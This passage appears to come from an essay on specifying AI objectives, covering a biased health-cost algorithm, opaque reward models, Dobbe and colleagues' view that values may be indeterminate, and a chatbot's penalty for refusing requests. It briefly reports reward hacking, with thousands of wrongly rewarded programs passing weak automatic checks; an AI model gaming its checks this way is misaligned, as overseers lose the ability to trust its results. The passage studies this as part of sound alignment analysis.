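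The reply about inspection works well here, and one of Laufer and colleagues' own examples supports it. A program that assessed about 200 million Americans a year for extra health care predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs. Black patients had had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so the program recommended too few of them. Researchers could trace the bias because they could see the program's objective. Laufer and colleagues therefore want designers to document what they optimise.

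A reward model is harder to inspect than a formula for health costs, because its objective is spread across the weights of a large network. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers rarely released their reward models, so outsiders couldn't test them for inputs that score unexpectedly high. Automatic checks are much easier to examine. Zhang could review all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs from the main experiment, and the larger set of tests removed the inflation.

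Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, object that there may be no correct objective to find. They compare "safe" with "heap", whose meaning doesn't settle how many grains of sand are enough. They distinguish uncertainty, where a machine has yet to learn some fact, from indeterminacy, where people have not yet agreed on a standard. More data can reduce uncertainty, but people have to deliberate to agree on a standard.

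Dobbe and colleagues describe three common responses to vagueness, each of which favours a different kind of feedback. People who think a sharp boundary exists try to learn it from preferences, as Russell does. People who think values can't all be measured on one scale defend the right to refuse a system altogether. People who think meaning depends on a community's usage tend to agree on measures, such as equal outcomes for different groups. Dobbe and colleagues find each response incomplete. Learning from behaviour, for instance, works badly when behaviour is hard to observe or when observing it amounts to surveillance. They want developers to seek feedback, including dissent, from everyone affected throughout a system's life. They present this as a return to cybernetics, in which the feedback loop includes the people who set the goal as well as the machine that pursues it.

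An explicit objective can also help with this, because it gives dissenters something specific to dispute. If a chatbot loses one point for refusing a request, a doctor can argue that the penalty is too high for questions about drug doses, and a patient can argue that it is too low. Both need to see the penalty, and the developer needs a way to decide between them, which the reward function doesn't provide.
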